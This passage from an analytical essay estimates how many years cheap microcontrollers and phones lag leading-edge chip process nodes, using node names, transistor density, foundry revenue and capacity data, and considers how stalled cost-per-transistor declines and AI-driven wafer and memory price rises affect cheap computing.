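Other makers of advanced microcontrollers lag by about the same range. Renesas used 40 nm in its RX64M in 2014, seven years after the node's first production and two years before ST. Espressif used 40 nm in the ESP32, a popular chip with Wi-Fi, in 2016, a lag of nine years. Nordic used 55 nm, a variant of 65 nm, in its nRF52 radio microcontroller in 2015, a lag of ten years. NXP announced a 28 nm microcontroller, the i.MX RT1170, in 2019, a lag of nine years.

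The only data point for ten-cent microcontrollers is the CH32V003, and its 90 nm node is a guess. One uncertain date isn't enough to tell whether the lag is growing. If the chip is actually made at 110 nm, we don't know when ten-cent chips reached 90 nm, or whether they have yet.

### The years between moves

Customers keep buying a chip for years after its release, while its process gets older. Just before ST announced the STM32H7 in 2016, the newest process in any STM32 was 90 nm, which was then 13 years old. Just before the STM32N6, the newest was 40 nm, which was then 17 years old.

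The age of the newest process available in an STM32 therefore rises until a chip on a newer process launches, then falls. It was 7 years in 2010, rose to 13 by 2016, fell to 9, rose to 17 by 2024 and fell to 10. The average age was about 10 years between 2010 and 2016 and about 13 years between 2016 and 2024. That is an increase of three years, while the age at launch grew by one or two years from one launch to the next.

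Because of the sawtooth, treating a single chip as typical of its time can also give a misleading lag. A survey of STM32 chips would have shown a lag of 17 years in November 2024 but ten years in January 2025.

The first chip on a node is usually the most powerful in its range. TechInsights' *STM32V8 Bridges the MPU Gap With 18nm FD-SOI, PCM* (2026) describes the STM32V8 as reaching the performance of an application processor, the kind of chip that runs a phone or tablet. ST's cheaper lines may not use 18 nm for years, if ever.

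### Lags measured by density

Since equal node names can hide different densities, a better way to measure the lag is to find when the leading edge first reached the density of the cheap chip. Densities normally fall between two nodes, so the date has to come from interpolation. If density grew exponentially from D₁ in year t₁ to D₂ in year t₂, it reached D in year

t = t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) × ln(D / D₁) / ln(D₂ / D₁)

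The Raspberry Pi 5 shows how this works. Intel's 22 nm process of 2012 held about 15 million transistors per square millimetre and its 14 nm process of 2014 about 37 million. TSMC's 16 nm process holds about 29 million, which the formula places in the middle of 2013. The Raspberry Pi 5 came out in October 2023, so its lag is a little over ten years by density, compared with nine by node name. (Companies calculate these densities from slightly different mixes of circuits, so the extra year is uncertain.)

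The only published comparison for the STM32V8's process is with ST's own 40 nm process, which has a third of the logic density. If ST's 40 nm process was about as dense as TSMC's, and density doubled at 28 nm in 2011 and again at 20 nm in 2014, then density reached three times the 40 nm level in late 2012. The chip appeared in November 2025, so it lags by about 13 years in density. The lag by name is only 11 years, measured from the first 14 nm production in 2014. The "18 nm" label makes the process look about a year and a half newer than its logic density does.

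The name 22 nm is even more misleading. Intel introduced a 22 nm process with FinFETs in 2012, but TSMC's 22 nm ultra-low-power process is derived from its 28 nm technology and has older, planar transistors. Nordic announced its nRF54L microcontrollers on TSMC's 22 nm technology in 2023. A forecaster who measured their lag from Intel's process would get 11 years, but the generation they belong to was 13 years old.

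For older chips, the correction nearly disappears. TSMC's 90 nm process had twice the gate density of its 130 nm process, close to the 2.09 times, or (130/90)², expected from the process names. If ST's 90 nm process was similar, the lag of about 7 years in 2010 needs no adjustment. The STM32 lag therefore grew more than the process names imply, reaching about 13 years for the STM32V8.

### When does a chip count as produced?

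Relying on press releases can easily shift a first-use date by a year. ST first announced its 90 nm STM32 chips in October 2009, promising samples that quarter and full production in 2010 (STMicroelectronics, *ST Unveils World's First ARM Cortex-M Series Microcontrollers*, 2009). On 1 March 2010 it announced the "availability of production devices", but in the same release it said that the new devices were still "sampling at lead customers" and that product details would follow later in the year. The F-2 family did not launch until 30 November (Giovino, *STMicroelectronics STM32F-2 Cortex-M3 is Fast and Powerful*, 2010). The lag is six years if measured to the first announcement and seven if measured to the launch.

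Process announcements come even earlier. In February 2010, before the 90 nm STM32 had launched, STMicroelectronics (2010) announced a 55 nm flash process for its next generation of car microcontrollers. This was only a plan, so the date of the press release should not be taken as the date 55 nm microcontrollers became available.

The same problem affects the start of the lag. TSMC began risk production at 16 nm in 2013, delivered the first fully working customer chip in 2014 and began mass production in the third quarter of 2015. The STM32N6 was therefore 11, 10 or 9 years behind, depending on the milestone. The worst mistake is to use different kinds of milestone for the start and end of the lag. For the STM32V8, counting from TSMC's mass production to STMicroelectronics' announcement gives 10 years. But STMicroelectronics planned to supply major equipment makers only from early 2026, so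 counting from mass production to volume supply gives at least 10.5 years.

The table also depends on what makers choose to publicise. Companies advertise reaching a new node, as ST did each time, but usually leave the node out when they launch a chip on a 15-year-old process. Even some early uses get little attention. ST's 2009 release mentioned that its 90 nm flash was already in its smart-card and car chips, which had been publicised much less than a "world's first". Undiscovered early uses like these can only make the true node lag shorter, so the published dates can overstate it. The dates can also understate typical lag, because leaving out old nodes makes the average chip look newer than it is.

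### What TSMC's revenue shows

The typical lag depends on what factories produce, and TSMC publishes its wafer revenue by node. The table uses the 2025 figures compiled in Stock Analysis' *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (TSM)* (2025) and counts each node's age in 2025 from its first production anywhere.

| Node | Share of wafer revenue | Age in years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 nm | 24% | 3 |
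| 5 nm | 36% | 5 |
| 7 nm | 14% | 7 |
| 16/20 nm | 7% | 11 |
| 28 nm | 7% | 15 |
| 40/45 nm | 3% | 18 |
| 65 nm | 4% | 20 |
| 90 nm | 1% | 22 |
| 110/130 nm | 1% | 24 |
| 150/180 nm | 3% | 26 |

Weighted by revenue, the average process was about eight years old. The mature nodes, those of 28 nm and above, are more relevant to cheap chips. They brought in 19% of revenue, and their average age, weighted the same way, was 19 years.

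The average process is older when we count wafers instead of dollars. For illustration, if wafers at 7 nm and below sell for five times as much as the others, they make up only 36% of wafers, and the average wafer uses a process about 12 years old.

The average process is older still if we count chips instead of wafers. A wafer of 2 square millimetre microcontrollers holds as many chips as 50 wafers of 100 square millimetre phone processors. If every new wafer held phone processors and every old one held microcontrollers, about 99% of the chips would come from the older nodes, and the average chip would use a process about 17 years old. Real wafers are more varied, but the average age at one company in one year can be 8, 12 or 17 years, depending on whether we count dollars, wafers or chips.

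When leading-edge sales boom, older nodes make up a smaller share of TSMC's revenue, even if cheap chips aren't getting any newer. Nodes older than 7 nm fell from 26% of wafer revenue in 2025 to 23% in the second quarter of 2026, based on figures from TSMC (2026), and to 21% in the third. But the company's total revenue in the third quarter was $46.7 billion, 41% more than a year earlier, as 黃 reported. If older nodes had their 2025 average share of 26% in the third quarter of that year, their revenue grew from about $8.6 billion to $9.8 billion. Some of that growth could be from higher prices, and total revenue includes a little that isn't from wafers.

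### The rest of the industry

TSMC specialises in new nodes, so its mix of nodes isn't typical. It had 68% of the open foundry market in 2025 but only about 32% of semiconductor manufacturing as a whole, according to Yole Group's *The global race for semiconductor manufacturing dominance*. UMC, another Taiwanese foundry, has a very different mix. Tom's Hardware's *The trailing edge foundry roadmap examined* puts 22 and 28 nm at 34 to 36% of its wafer revenue. UMC's fastest-growing process is 22 nm, whose revenue rose 93% in 2025 as customers moved to a generation that is already about 16 years old.

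Most of the world's chip manufacturing capacity is still at older nodes, chiefly 90 to 45 nm and 40 to 22 nm, according to Troadec's *Capacity geography and the rise of advanced nodes in the semiconductor industry*. However, memory factories can distort the average. OECD's *The chip landscape* attributes most capacity between 6 and 22 nm to makers of DRAM and NAND, the main memory and storage chips in computers and phones, so we can't infer anything about cheap processors from it.

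The OECD also estimates monthly capacity for logic chips alone, measured in 200 mm wafer equivalents. At 20 nm and above, the three largest producers are China with 4.23 million, Taiwan with 2.48 million and Japan with 1.24 million, for a total of 7.95 million. Below 20 nm, the three largest are Taiwan, the United States and China, which together have 2.78 million. Mature processes, those at 20 nm and above, make up 74% of the two totals combined.

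That figure is probably too high for logic. The OECD counts a fab's whole capacity under every type of chip it can make, and only about a quarter of the fabs that can make mature logic make nothing else, while nearly all the advanced ones are specialised. If only half the mature capacity went to logic, the mature share would be 59%. Some mature capacity also stands idle. Yole Group estimates that foundries worldwide used 73% of their capacity in 2025, and demand was weaker at the older nodes.

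An opposite error can make fabs look more advanced than they are. When the OECD compared sources, it found that one major database lists a single feature size per fab, often the smallest the fab can make. For GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, the database leaves out the 28, 55 and 130 nm processes that the company offers and includes 9 and 180 nm processes that the company doesn't list. A fab that mostly makes 90 nm wafers but has a small 40 nm line could count entirely as 40 nm.

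Even the 59% figure puts the median logic wafer at 20 nm or above. Few manufacturers use 20 nm, and foundries' 22 nm belongs with 28 nm, so the median process was probably at least 15 years old in 2025. In the survey of foundry wafers from 2004 to 2010, the median wafer in 2010 used a 180 nm process, which was then 11 years old. This suggests that the typical lag has grown by several years since. However, the survey covered only foundries and recorded actual purchases, so the two medians aren't strictly comparable.

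Older capacity figures show a similar pattern. At the end of 2012, about 22% of the world's wafer capacity was for the 90, 130 and 180 nm generations, which were then 9 to 13 years old, according to Design & Reuse's *More Than One Fourth of Industry Wafer Capacity Dedicated to <40nm Process*. About 27% was for features smaller than 40 nm, but that group included the densest memory.

### New designs on old processes

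Old nodes could dominate production simply because old products sell for a long time. Data on new designs help to test this. *NSF Integrated Circuit Research, Education and Workforce Development Workshop Final Report* (Guthaus, Batten and colleagues, 2023) covers bookings with two services that combine many customers' prototypes on one wafer: Europractice in 2021, and MOSIS in the United States from 2018 to May 2022. Processes of 40 nm and above made up nearly three quarters of the bookings, so at least half of these new designs used a generation more than a decade old.

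This is weak evidence about commercial volume. Many of the customers are universities, which choose old nodes because they are cheap and easier to teach with, and because newer ones come with restrictive legal agreements. Each booking also counts once, whether the design is a student project or sells a hundred million units. But the bookings do show that people routinely start new designs on old nodes.

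A single phone can contain a processor two years behind the leading edge and a touchscreen controller 14 years behind. Mahatme, who worked at the processor designer Arm, read a teardown of a new smartphone and found 180 nm technology used for the touchscreen controller, the screen's lighting and the power management. *Why Maturity and Cost Make 180nm the 'hot node' again* (Mahatme, 2013) reports that most smartphones had one or two chips on the newest node and three or four on mature ones. Some designers were only then moving from 350 nm to 180 nm, 14 years after 180 nm entered production. Arm earned royalties from 180 nm designs, which gave it a reason to be enthusiastic, but the mix of old and new chips in a phone is easy to check in a teardown.

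### The typical microcontroller

Nobody seems to publish free figures for microcontroller production by node. Yole Group's *Status of the Microcontroller Industry 2026* (2026) covers the question for paying clients. As a rough guide, the OECD lists microcontrollers among the main products of two node ranges, 22 to 45 nm and 45 to 90 nm. The most common nodes in those ranges are 28, 40 and 65 nm, which were 15, 18 and 20 years old in 2025.

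In 2018, the memory analyst Jim Handy said that most microcontrollers used 130 nm or larger. The 130 nm process was then 17 years old, which suggests an even longer lag. Both sources could be right if microcontrollers moved to newer processes in the meantime, or if the OECD's list reflects capacity more than the number of chips sold. For microcontrollers as a group, 15 to 20 years is a reasonable estimate of the typical lag, roughly twice the node lag of the advanced ones.

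Ten-cent microcontrollers are probably at the upper end of that range or beyond it. The CH32V003 was a new design in 2023, and even it was apparently about 20 years behind. Older chips at similar prices must be further behind, like the 1,200 nm PIC12C508, which was still on sale in 2013. Companies that sell ten-cent chips have little reason to disclose which process they use, so better estimates will have to come from opening the packages and measuring the dies.

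## Do cheap chips still gain if new transistors no longer cost less?

For decades, moving a cheap chip to a newer node made its transistors cheaper, even if the move came ten or twenty years late. Nodes newer than 28 nm may not offer that saving. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports a presentation by Milind Shah of Google at IEDM, a conference for chip engineers, in which the cost per transistor stops falling at 28 nm. Many cheap chips still use older nodes, so they can still save some money by moving to 28 nm. How much they save depends on the node's cost when they move, which can be very different from its cost at launch.

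### The flat line after 28 nm

Shah's chart gives the cost of 100 million transistors on each node as a multiple of the cost at 28 nm. Up to 28 nm, each new node had cut the cost to about 0.7 times its previous level. Since then it has stayed flat or risen. If the old pattern had continued through 20, 16, 10, 7 and 5 nm, a 5 nm transistor would cost 0.7⁵, or about a sixth, of what a 28 nm one does. Zvi Or-Bach, chief executive of MonolithIC 3D, had reached the same conclusion in 2014. (His company works on stacking circuits, an alternative to shrinking them.)

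A flat cost per transistor means that the cost of a wafer has risen as fast as density. It used to rise more slowly. Down to 28 nm, the rise of 25 to 30% in wafer cost at each node came with about 50% more dies per wafer, which cut the cost of a die by 20 to 25%, according to the Synopsys engineer in Semiconductor Engineering. (The first two figures actually give a saving of 13 to 17%, so all three are rough.)

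At 20 nm, manufacturers began printing the finest layers in two or more exposures because their light, with a wavelength of 193 nm, could not print such fine patterns in one. FinFETs added more steps. At 7 and 5 nm, manufacturers introduced extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV), which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm and machines that cost about $200 million each.

Larger wafers used to offset increases like these. Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore’s Law*, points to the switch from 200 mm to 300 mm wafers around 2002, which sharply reduced the cost of processing each square millimetre. Intel expected 450 mm wafers to do the same at 22 nm, but chipmakers had not adopted them by 2020.

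Shah's chart leaves out speed and energy use, which kept improving. It also gives one cost per node, although a node's cost changes as it ages. If all the costs come from the same year, 28 nm benefits from older machines that the foundry has largely paid for, and the newer nodes would look better if compared at equal age. If each cost dates from the node's launch, there is no such bias. Flamm warns that such charts rarely come with their assumptions about products, volumes and costs. Some seem to include the customer's design and mask costs, while others cover only the foundry's processing.

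Other evidence supports the stall, at least for the first nodes after 28 nm. Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom complained publicly that their manufacturing costs were no longer falling as they used to. Customers have a reason to complain about prices, but Nvidia and AMD also acted on the complaint by skipping 20 nm and making graphics processors at 28 nm from 2011 to 2016. Samsung's director of foundry marketing said in 2015 that the cost per transistor had risen at 14 nm and would keep rising. His statement is more convincing because he was trying to sell 14 nm wafers at the time.

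### How fast transistors used to get cheaper

Flamm, an economist at the University of Texas, explains the earlier decline with simple arithmetic. Each node halved the area of a transistor, and larger wafers kept the cost of processing a given area roughly constant. The cost per transistor therefore halved with each node. If a new node arrives every T years and multiplies the cost by r, then

yearly fall in cost = 1 − r^(1/T)

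With r at 0.5, the cost of making a transistor falls by 21% a year if a new node arrives every three years, and by 29% a year if one arrives every two years. This is the basis of Flamm's estimate that the cost used to fall by 20 to 30% a year.

The decline can therefore slow because each node saves less or because nodes arrive less often. Intel's 10 nm process shows the effect of a delay. In 2015, Intel forecast that a 10 nm transistor would cost 41% less than a 14 nm one. If the process had arrived in late 2017 as planned, the cost would have fallen by about 15% a year. It arrived two years late, which reduced the fall to 9.7% a year. (Flamm gives 21% for the original schedule, but that seems to count one year too few.)

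Intel was the main company to dispute that transistors had stopped getting cheaper. In 2012 it told investors that its cost per transistor had fallen by 89% between 90 nm and 22 nm. In 2015 it put the fall between the same nodes at 74%, and showed faster falls after 22 nm. Flamm thinks Intel had switched from using the density of real chips to using a theoretical density that ignores the extra space needed for wiring. Intel also made 300 to 400 million processors a year, so its mask cost per chip was lower than almost any foundry customer's. Even if Intel's transistors did keep getting cheaper, a company selling a few million microcontrollers could not have bought them at that cost.

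Price declines slowed along with cost declines. The table gives Flamm's yearly price changes for memory chips exported by Korean manufacturers and for Intel's desktop processors. All are adjusted, at least roughly, for improvements in the chips.

| Product | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM | −38% (2005 to 2011) | +2% (2011 to 2016) |
| Flash memory | −27% (2005 to 2011) | −13% (2011 to 2016) |
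| Intel desktop processors | −50% (2001 to 2004) | −3.5% (2010 to 2014) |

Foundry wafers followed the same pattern a little earlier. The index of foundry transactions from 2004 to 2010 fell by 16% in 2005 but by only 8% in 2010, before the 28 nm stall could have affected it.

### The dispute over Intel processors

Economists disagree about whether processor prices stopped falling quickly. Flamm discusses a 2018 paper by Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, who used the same Intel price lists and found that prices fell about 42% a year in both 2000–2004 and 2009–2013, and 46% a year in between. Over four years, a fall of 42% a year reduces a price to 11% of its starting level, compared with 87% at Flamm's rate of 3.5% a year.

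Both indexes use regressions to estimate how much the price of a processor of constant quality has changed, but they measure quality differently. Flamm includes clock speed, number of cores, on-chip memory, power use and several other features. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel use only the processor's score on a set of test programs, and they use prices from only the first year after each processor's launch.

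They used early prices because, by about 2011, Intel had almost stopped cutting the list prices of older models when faster ones came out. If it was secretly giving large customers discounts on the older models instead, the list prices would understate the fall in prices.

Flamm looked for such discounts by comparing list prices with what internet shops charged for 163 processor models. As models aged, their shop prices did not fall any faster relative to list prices after 2006 than before. But his shop data end in 2010, so they miss most of the period when list prices stayed flat.

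Sawyer and So's 2017 work, which Flamm describes, provides a better argument against the 42% figure. They also used first-year prices and reproduced the rapid fall, but it became far smaller when they added other processor features to the regression. The result therefore depends on treating a test score as the only measure of quality. Features such as extra memory raise a chip's manufacturing cost as well as its speed, and leaving them out can distort the estimated price change.

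That makes Flamm's slower rate more believable, but it doesn't show that Intel's costs had stopped falling. AMD was a weak competitor after 2010 and Intel was deliberately raising its profit margins, so some of the savings probably went to Intel's shareholders. Intel's prices are also a poor guide for cheap microcontrollers, which many companies sell.

### Counting transistors instead of products

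An index that covers every kind of chip would be more useful here. Byrne, Hamins-Puertolas and Harnish (2024), in *Transistors All the Way Down*, build one from factory data. They estimate the number of transistors that each plant makes and divide sales by it, which gives an average price per transistor. The count is

transistors = (N × U) × Δ × (S × L / G²)

where N is the number of wafers the plant can process, U the share of that capacity in use, Δ the number of dies on a wafer, S the area of a die, G the line width and L a correction for how tightly designers pack that type of chip. Δ × S is close to the area of the wafer, so the result depends mainly on how many wafers the plant makes and how dense they are. If a plant halves its line width and its sales double, the index counts four times as many transistors and the price of each one halves.

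For memory, the new index agrees well with official ones. For microprocessors, it falls less steeply in the late 1990s than other indexes do, and its decline has slowed in recent years, which fits Flamm's findings. In the new index, "other logic", a category that includes graphics processors, AI accelerators and phone processors, gets cheaper faster than microprocessors do. Official statistics show almost no fall in other logic prices because they average over broad types of chip and adjust little for quality. Byrne, Hamins-Puertolas and Harnish conclude that innovation has shifted towards these chips rather than slowed, and they credit demand from cryptocurrency and AI.

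The index can fall even if transistors stopped getting cheaper at 28 nm, because it averages prices over all nodes. Suppose a transistor costs 3 units at 90 nm and 1 unit at 28 nm and every later node. If the share of transistors made at 90 nm drops from half to a tenth, the average price falls 40%, from 2 units to 1.2, even though the price at each node stays the same.

The index's reliance on line widths is another weakness, because node names exaggerate some density gains. The index would overstate a move such as ST's from "40 nm" to "18 nm" unless the packing correction offsets the exaggeration. It also leaves out energy use. And because it combines very different chips, a fast fall in the price of AI accelerators could hide a slow one in the price of simple controllers.

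### If every node ages at the same rate

Makers of cheap chips rarely pay a node's launch price. They wait, and wafer prices fall as foundries pay off their equipment and compete with each other. Cheap chips may therefore keep gaining for a while even if the cost per transistor at launch stops falling from one node to the next.

If a transistor costs the same at launch on every node from 28 nm onwards, and that cost falls with age in the same way on each, a company that always adopts nodes 15 years after launch pays the same per transistor on every node. Moving from 28 nm to 16 nm, and later to 10 nm, therefore saves it nothing per transistor.

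Before 28 nm, the launch cost still fell by about 30% with each new node. The table applies this pattern and assumes, for illustration, that the cost halves in a node's first ten years. All figures are relative to 28 nm at launch.

| Node | Cost per transistor at launch | At age ten | Saving on the previous node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 nm | 5.9 | 3.0 | |
| 130 nm | 4.2 | 2.1 | 30% |
| 90 nm | 2.9 | 1.5 | 30% |
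| 65 nm | 2.0 | 1.0 | 30% |
| 40 nm | 1.4 | 0.7 | 30% |
| 28 nm | 1.0 | 0.5 | 30% |
| 16 nm | 1.0 | 0.5 | none |
| 7 nm | 1.0 | 0.5 | none |

The comparison is less favorable than this for a designer choosing a node today, because the available nodes differ in age. In 2026, 28 nm is 16 years old and 7 nm is eight. If the cost keeps halving every ten years, a 7 nm transistor costs 74% more than a 28 nm one. The gap closes only if 28 nm stops getting cheaper and the cost of 7 nm falls to the same level.

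The newer node still offers higher density and lower energy use, so a designer may pay for it to get longer battery life or more memory in a small package. But a vape controller maker who wants the same chip for less money has no reason to switch to it.

### How much is left before 28 nm?

On these assumptions, a chip at 180 nm has five more cost reductions available, which together cut the cost of a transistor by 83%. A chip at 90 nm has three, worth 66%, and one at 40 nm has a single reduction of 30%. But these savings apply only to circuits that shrink, because everything else on the die takes up the same area on a more expensive wafer.

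The next table gives the relative silicon cost of a 90 nm chip when it moves to newer nodes of the same age. It assumes that density doubles with each node and that the rest of the die doesn't shrink. The cost per transistor falls by 30% per node down to 28 nm and then stays flat.

| Share of the 90 nm die that shrinks | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm | 16 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
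| 90% | 1 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| 80% | 1 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 1.37 |
| 60% | 1 | 0.98 | 1.08 | 1.30 | 2.40 |

A chip with 90% logic and memory keeps getting cheaper down to 28 nm. With 80%, it is cheapest at 40 nm, and with 60%, the savings practically end at 65 nm. The table slightly understates the savings because analogue circuits usually shrink somewhat, but it also overstates them by leaving out the cost of new masks. Many small chips may therefore stop getting cheaper before 28 nm.

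Beyond 28 nm, the calculation gets simpler. If a transistor costs the same on both nodes and the new node is k times as dense, a wafer must cost k times as much. With a fraction f of the die that can't shrink,

new silicon cost / old silicon cost = 1 + f × (k − 1)

If the cost per transistor stays flat, moving a chip to a denser process never lowers the cost of its silicon, and raises it if part of the die can't shrink. EmbeddedRelated assumed that 44% of the die can't shrink in Raspberry Pi's RP2040. On that assumption, doubling the density would make the silicon cost 44% more. Nearly every microcontroller would cost more for the same reason.

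Chipmakers and their customers seem to be acting on this. Semiconductor Engineering expects designs to accumulate at 28 nm, the last generation with flat transistors, unless a newer node offers a compelling benefit. GlobalFoundries stopped developing a 7 nm process in 2018. Its chief executive said that most of its customers had no plans to use one and that demand for 14 and 16 nm was half that for 28 nm.

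Flamm describes a similar change at much older nodes. Most chip production used to move to newer nodes eventually. Planners at Sematech, an American research consortium, assumed that a company would upgrade a fab at most twice before closing it. But by 2016, forecasters expected capacity for 200 mm wafers, which can't use the newer processes, to grow almost 20% by 2020. Flamm attributes this mainly to the cost of designs and masks on newer nodes, which is too high for chips that sell in small numbers.

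### Do EUV nodes get cheaper with age?

The argument so far assumes that every node ages in the same way. EUV nodes could age faster, because equipment makes up more of their cost. Suppose equipment accounts for 55% of the cost of an ordinary wafer and 70% of an EUV wafer. When the foundry has paid for the machines, the first wafer costs 45% of what it did originally and the second only 30%. If the two started with the same cost per transistor, the EUV transistor would end up a third cheaper. Cheap chips could then gain from newer nodes again, just later than usual. (EUV machines may also cost more to run and maintain, which would reduce the gain.)

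That calculation covers costs, but customers pay prices, and so far prices for EUV nodes have been rising. TechInsights' *TSMC Leading Edge Wafer Pricing and Corporate Outlook* (2026) reports that TSMC is raising its leading-edge prices every year. According to 赵's *报道：台积电已通知客户，成熟制程2027年1月起涨价*, a Chinese news report from July 2026, the bank Nomura expects 2, 3 and 5 nm wafers to cost 5 to 10% more in 2027. The 5 nm node will be seven years old by then. If its wafer price had fallen by 11.4% a year, as foundry wafer prices did between 2004 and 2010, it would be 43% of the original price.

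Equal ageing clearly fails here, but the failure may be temporary. AI companies' demand for advanced chips far exceeds what TSMC can make, so customers are competing for 5 nm capacity that phone makers would otherwise have left to cheaper products. If that demand weakened, TSMC could cut prices substantially and still cover its running costs.

Weak competition is likely to last longer. Older nodes got cheaper partly because second and third foundries offered them at a discount, and Chinese foundries offered some of the largest discounts. By 2019, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel were still developing processes below 10 nm. Export controls have kept EUV machines out of China, so its foundries can't easily offer these processes at a discount, as they did with 65 nm.

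An EUV node also needs new customers when the first ones leave. Michael Cy Wang of UMC told Semiconductor Engineering that 3 nm had two or three customers and 7 nm perhaps five to ten, compared with dozens or more at 22 and 28 nm. He said that when a few large customers leave together, the fab is left with unused capacity, which he called a "loading void". UMC would benefit from this because it sells 22 and 28 nm wafers, but the 10 nm node has already faded for lack of customers. Semiconductor Engineering expects existing products to sustain 7 and 5 nm at first, but does not predict whether new designs will fill the lines three years later.

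It seems safer to forecast that EUV nodes will reach cheap chips later than 28 nm did, if at all. The case for faster ageing rests on accounting costs that nobody has yet seen passed on to a maker of cheap chips.

### Wafer prices in 2026

Mature wafers are getting more expensive too. 赵 reports an estimate by the research firm TrendForce that foundry prices rose by 5 to 15% on average in the first half of 2026. TSMC has told chip designers that it will raise its mature wafer prices from January 2027, for the first time in over three years. TechNode's *TSMC to raise mature-node foundry prices starting January 2027* (2026) reports the same, citing several Taiwanese outlets. 赵 expects an increase of less than 10%, varying by customer and product. *TSMC Plans To Raise Semiconductor Prices By 10% In 2027* (Sohail, 2026) gives 10% and quotes a TSMC spokesperson who called the decision "not opportunistic".

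Other foundries are following or have gone further:

- UMC's chief executive, Jason Wang, expects the company's average selling price to rise by about 10% in 2027, according to Chen (2026), in *UMC targets 10% ASP growth in 2027*. Some of that could come from customers moving to its more expensive 22 nm wafers.
- Powerchip, another Taiwanese foundry, is reportedly asking for 40% more, according to 财联社's *多家晶圆代工厂，酝酿涨价* (2026).
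- Mature wafers in general will cost 4 to 8% more in the first quarter of 2027, according to a research firm's forecast in 三立新聞網's *成熟製程需求旺 推動晶圓二哥新評價*.

The cause is mostly AI, even though AI processors don't use these nodes. An AI server needs many simple chips around each processor to regulate power, measure temperature and control other parts. 财联社 reports that orders for power chips have filled 200 mm fabs while TSMC and Samsung are cutting their 200 mm capacity. TSMC has also started to cut mature capacity on 300 mm wafers. UMC expected to use more than 90% of its capacity in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 73% for foundries worldwide in 2025.

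The maker of a ten-cent microcontroller can absorb a small increase in wafer prices. A 10% increase in the price of a $2,000 wafer adds 0.6 cents to the cost of a 2 square millimetre die. A 40% increase adds 2.3 cents, which is harder to absorb. Even 10% increases, repeated every year for four years, would raise wafer prices by 46% and cancel the 30% saving from moving to the next node.

### Chinese capacity

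China could push prices at mature nodes back down. The OECD estimates that China has about 70% more logic capacity than Taiwan at 20 nm and above, which makes it the largest producer at the nodes cheap chips use. The estimates cover a single point in time, so they don't show how quickly that capacity is growing.

For now, demand is absorbing that capacity. 财联社 reports that Taiwanese foundries have cut back on high-voltage processes and that the orders are going to mainland Chinese fabs. Chinese chip designers are also moving work to domestic foundries, which has made some 200 mm lines busier since mid-2025.

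If AI demand slows while those fabs stay open, they will need other customers. Chinese foundries have undercut Taiwanese ones before, and a foundry with idle machines has more reason to offer a discount. Companies that avoid Chinese fabs would benefit only indirectly, when UMC and others cut their prices to keep business. These price cuts could make 28 and 40 nm wafers much cheaper but would do little for nodes that need EUV.

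### The memory shortage and cheap phones

A more immediate problem for cheap phones is that AI companies have locked in about half of the available DRAM and NAND capacity, according to a December forecast from the research firm IDC, described in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026). Manufacturers shipped 533 million phones priced below $200 in 2025, and IDC expects shipments to fall by two thirds, to about 180 million, in 2027. Its previous forecast for 2027 was 285 million, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026).

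Total phone shipments should fall by much less, from 1.27 billion to 953 million, so cheap phones would drop from 42% of the market to 19%. Many phones will leave the cheap category only because their prices rise. IDC expects every major brand to raise prices by 10 to 30%. At 30%, a $160 phone would sell for $208 and no longer count as cheap, even though its processor is no more advanced.

The memory shortage could delay the first 3 nm phone under $200 by years, even if 3 nm processors became much cheaper. This would lengthen the lag measured for phones in this price range, and a forecaster who looked only at the phones would wrongly attribute the delay to the processors.

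This mostly doesn't affect microcontrollers. The vape's chip has memory on its own die, so its maker doesn't have to buy any from another company. Small Linux computers such as the Raspberry Pi need separate DRAM, so they are exposed in the same way as phones.

Forecasts of phone shipments during the shortage have been changing quickly. In August, IDC forecast a record 16.7% drop for 2026 (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*, 2026). By December it had reduced the expected drop to 14%, but it had also cut its forecast for 2027 by 72 million phones. Counterpoint Research expects 2027 shipments to be 81% of their 2025 level, compared with 75% in IDC's figures, and to recover to only 86% in 2028, according to GeekRadar's *Why a 6% smartphone rebound would still leave shipments below 2025* (2026).

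### What would remain after an AI slowdown?

Imagining that AI companies halve their orders helps separate lasting causes from temporary ones. Memory would probably get cheaper first. IDC already expects some relief in the second half of 2028 (Hunt, 2026, *Think PC prices are bad now?*), and lower demand should bring it forward. But DRAM prices had stopped falling between 2011 and 2016, long before the current shortage, so the end of the shortage may lower memory prices once without restoring the old declines of 30 or 40% a year.

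Mature wafer prices would probably fall as well. The foundries say they disagree. *Vanguard International Semiconductor sees AI demand lift mature-node prices through 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports that Vanguard calls the growth in AI demand structural and irreversible. But Vanguard is raising its prices, which gives it a reason to prefer that explanation, and it forecasts a shortage only through 2027. The rapid change from idle capacity in 2025 to nearly full fabs in 2026 looks more like the upswing of a cycle.

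A fall in AI orders would not restart the decline in cost per transistor that stalled at 28 nm. Newer nodes would still need multiple exposures, FinFETs and EUV, and foundries would have no larger wafer to spread the cost over. Masks and designs would also stay expensive. Prices at 7 and 5 nm could drop sharply as customers left, but they would be falling from a level that AI demand has kept unusually high.

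AI demand led TSMC to cut mature capacity, but weaker AI demand would not automatically reverse the cuts. A 28 nm line that TSMC has converted to 4 nm is unlikely to go back to making microcontrollers, so the line's former customers would still need another fab.

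## How can the lag be used to forecast cheap computing?

A forecaster who knows the lag can estimate the density of a future cheap chip by looking up the density of leading-edge chips that many years earlier. It is harder to judge whether the lag will stay the same and how the extra density will affect prices.

### A delayed copy of the leading edge

Suppose that cheap chips always have the density that the leading edge had L years earlier. If D(t) is the density of the leading edge in year t and C(t) is the density of the cheap chips, then

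C(t) = D(t − L)

If density at the leading edge doubles every T years, the gap between the two is

D(t) / C(t) = 2^(L/T)

If cheap chips lag the leading edge by ten years and density doubles every two years, leading-edge chips are 2⁵, or 32, times as dense as cheap ones. If doubling takes three years, the same lag makes them only about 10 times as dense.

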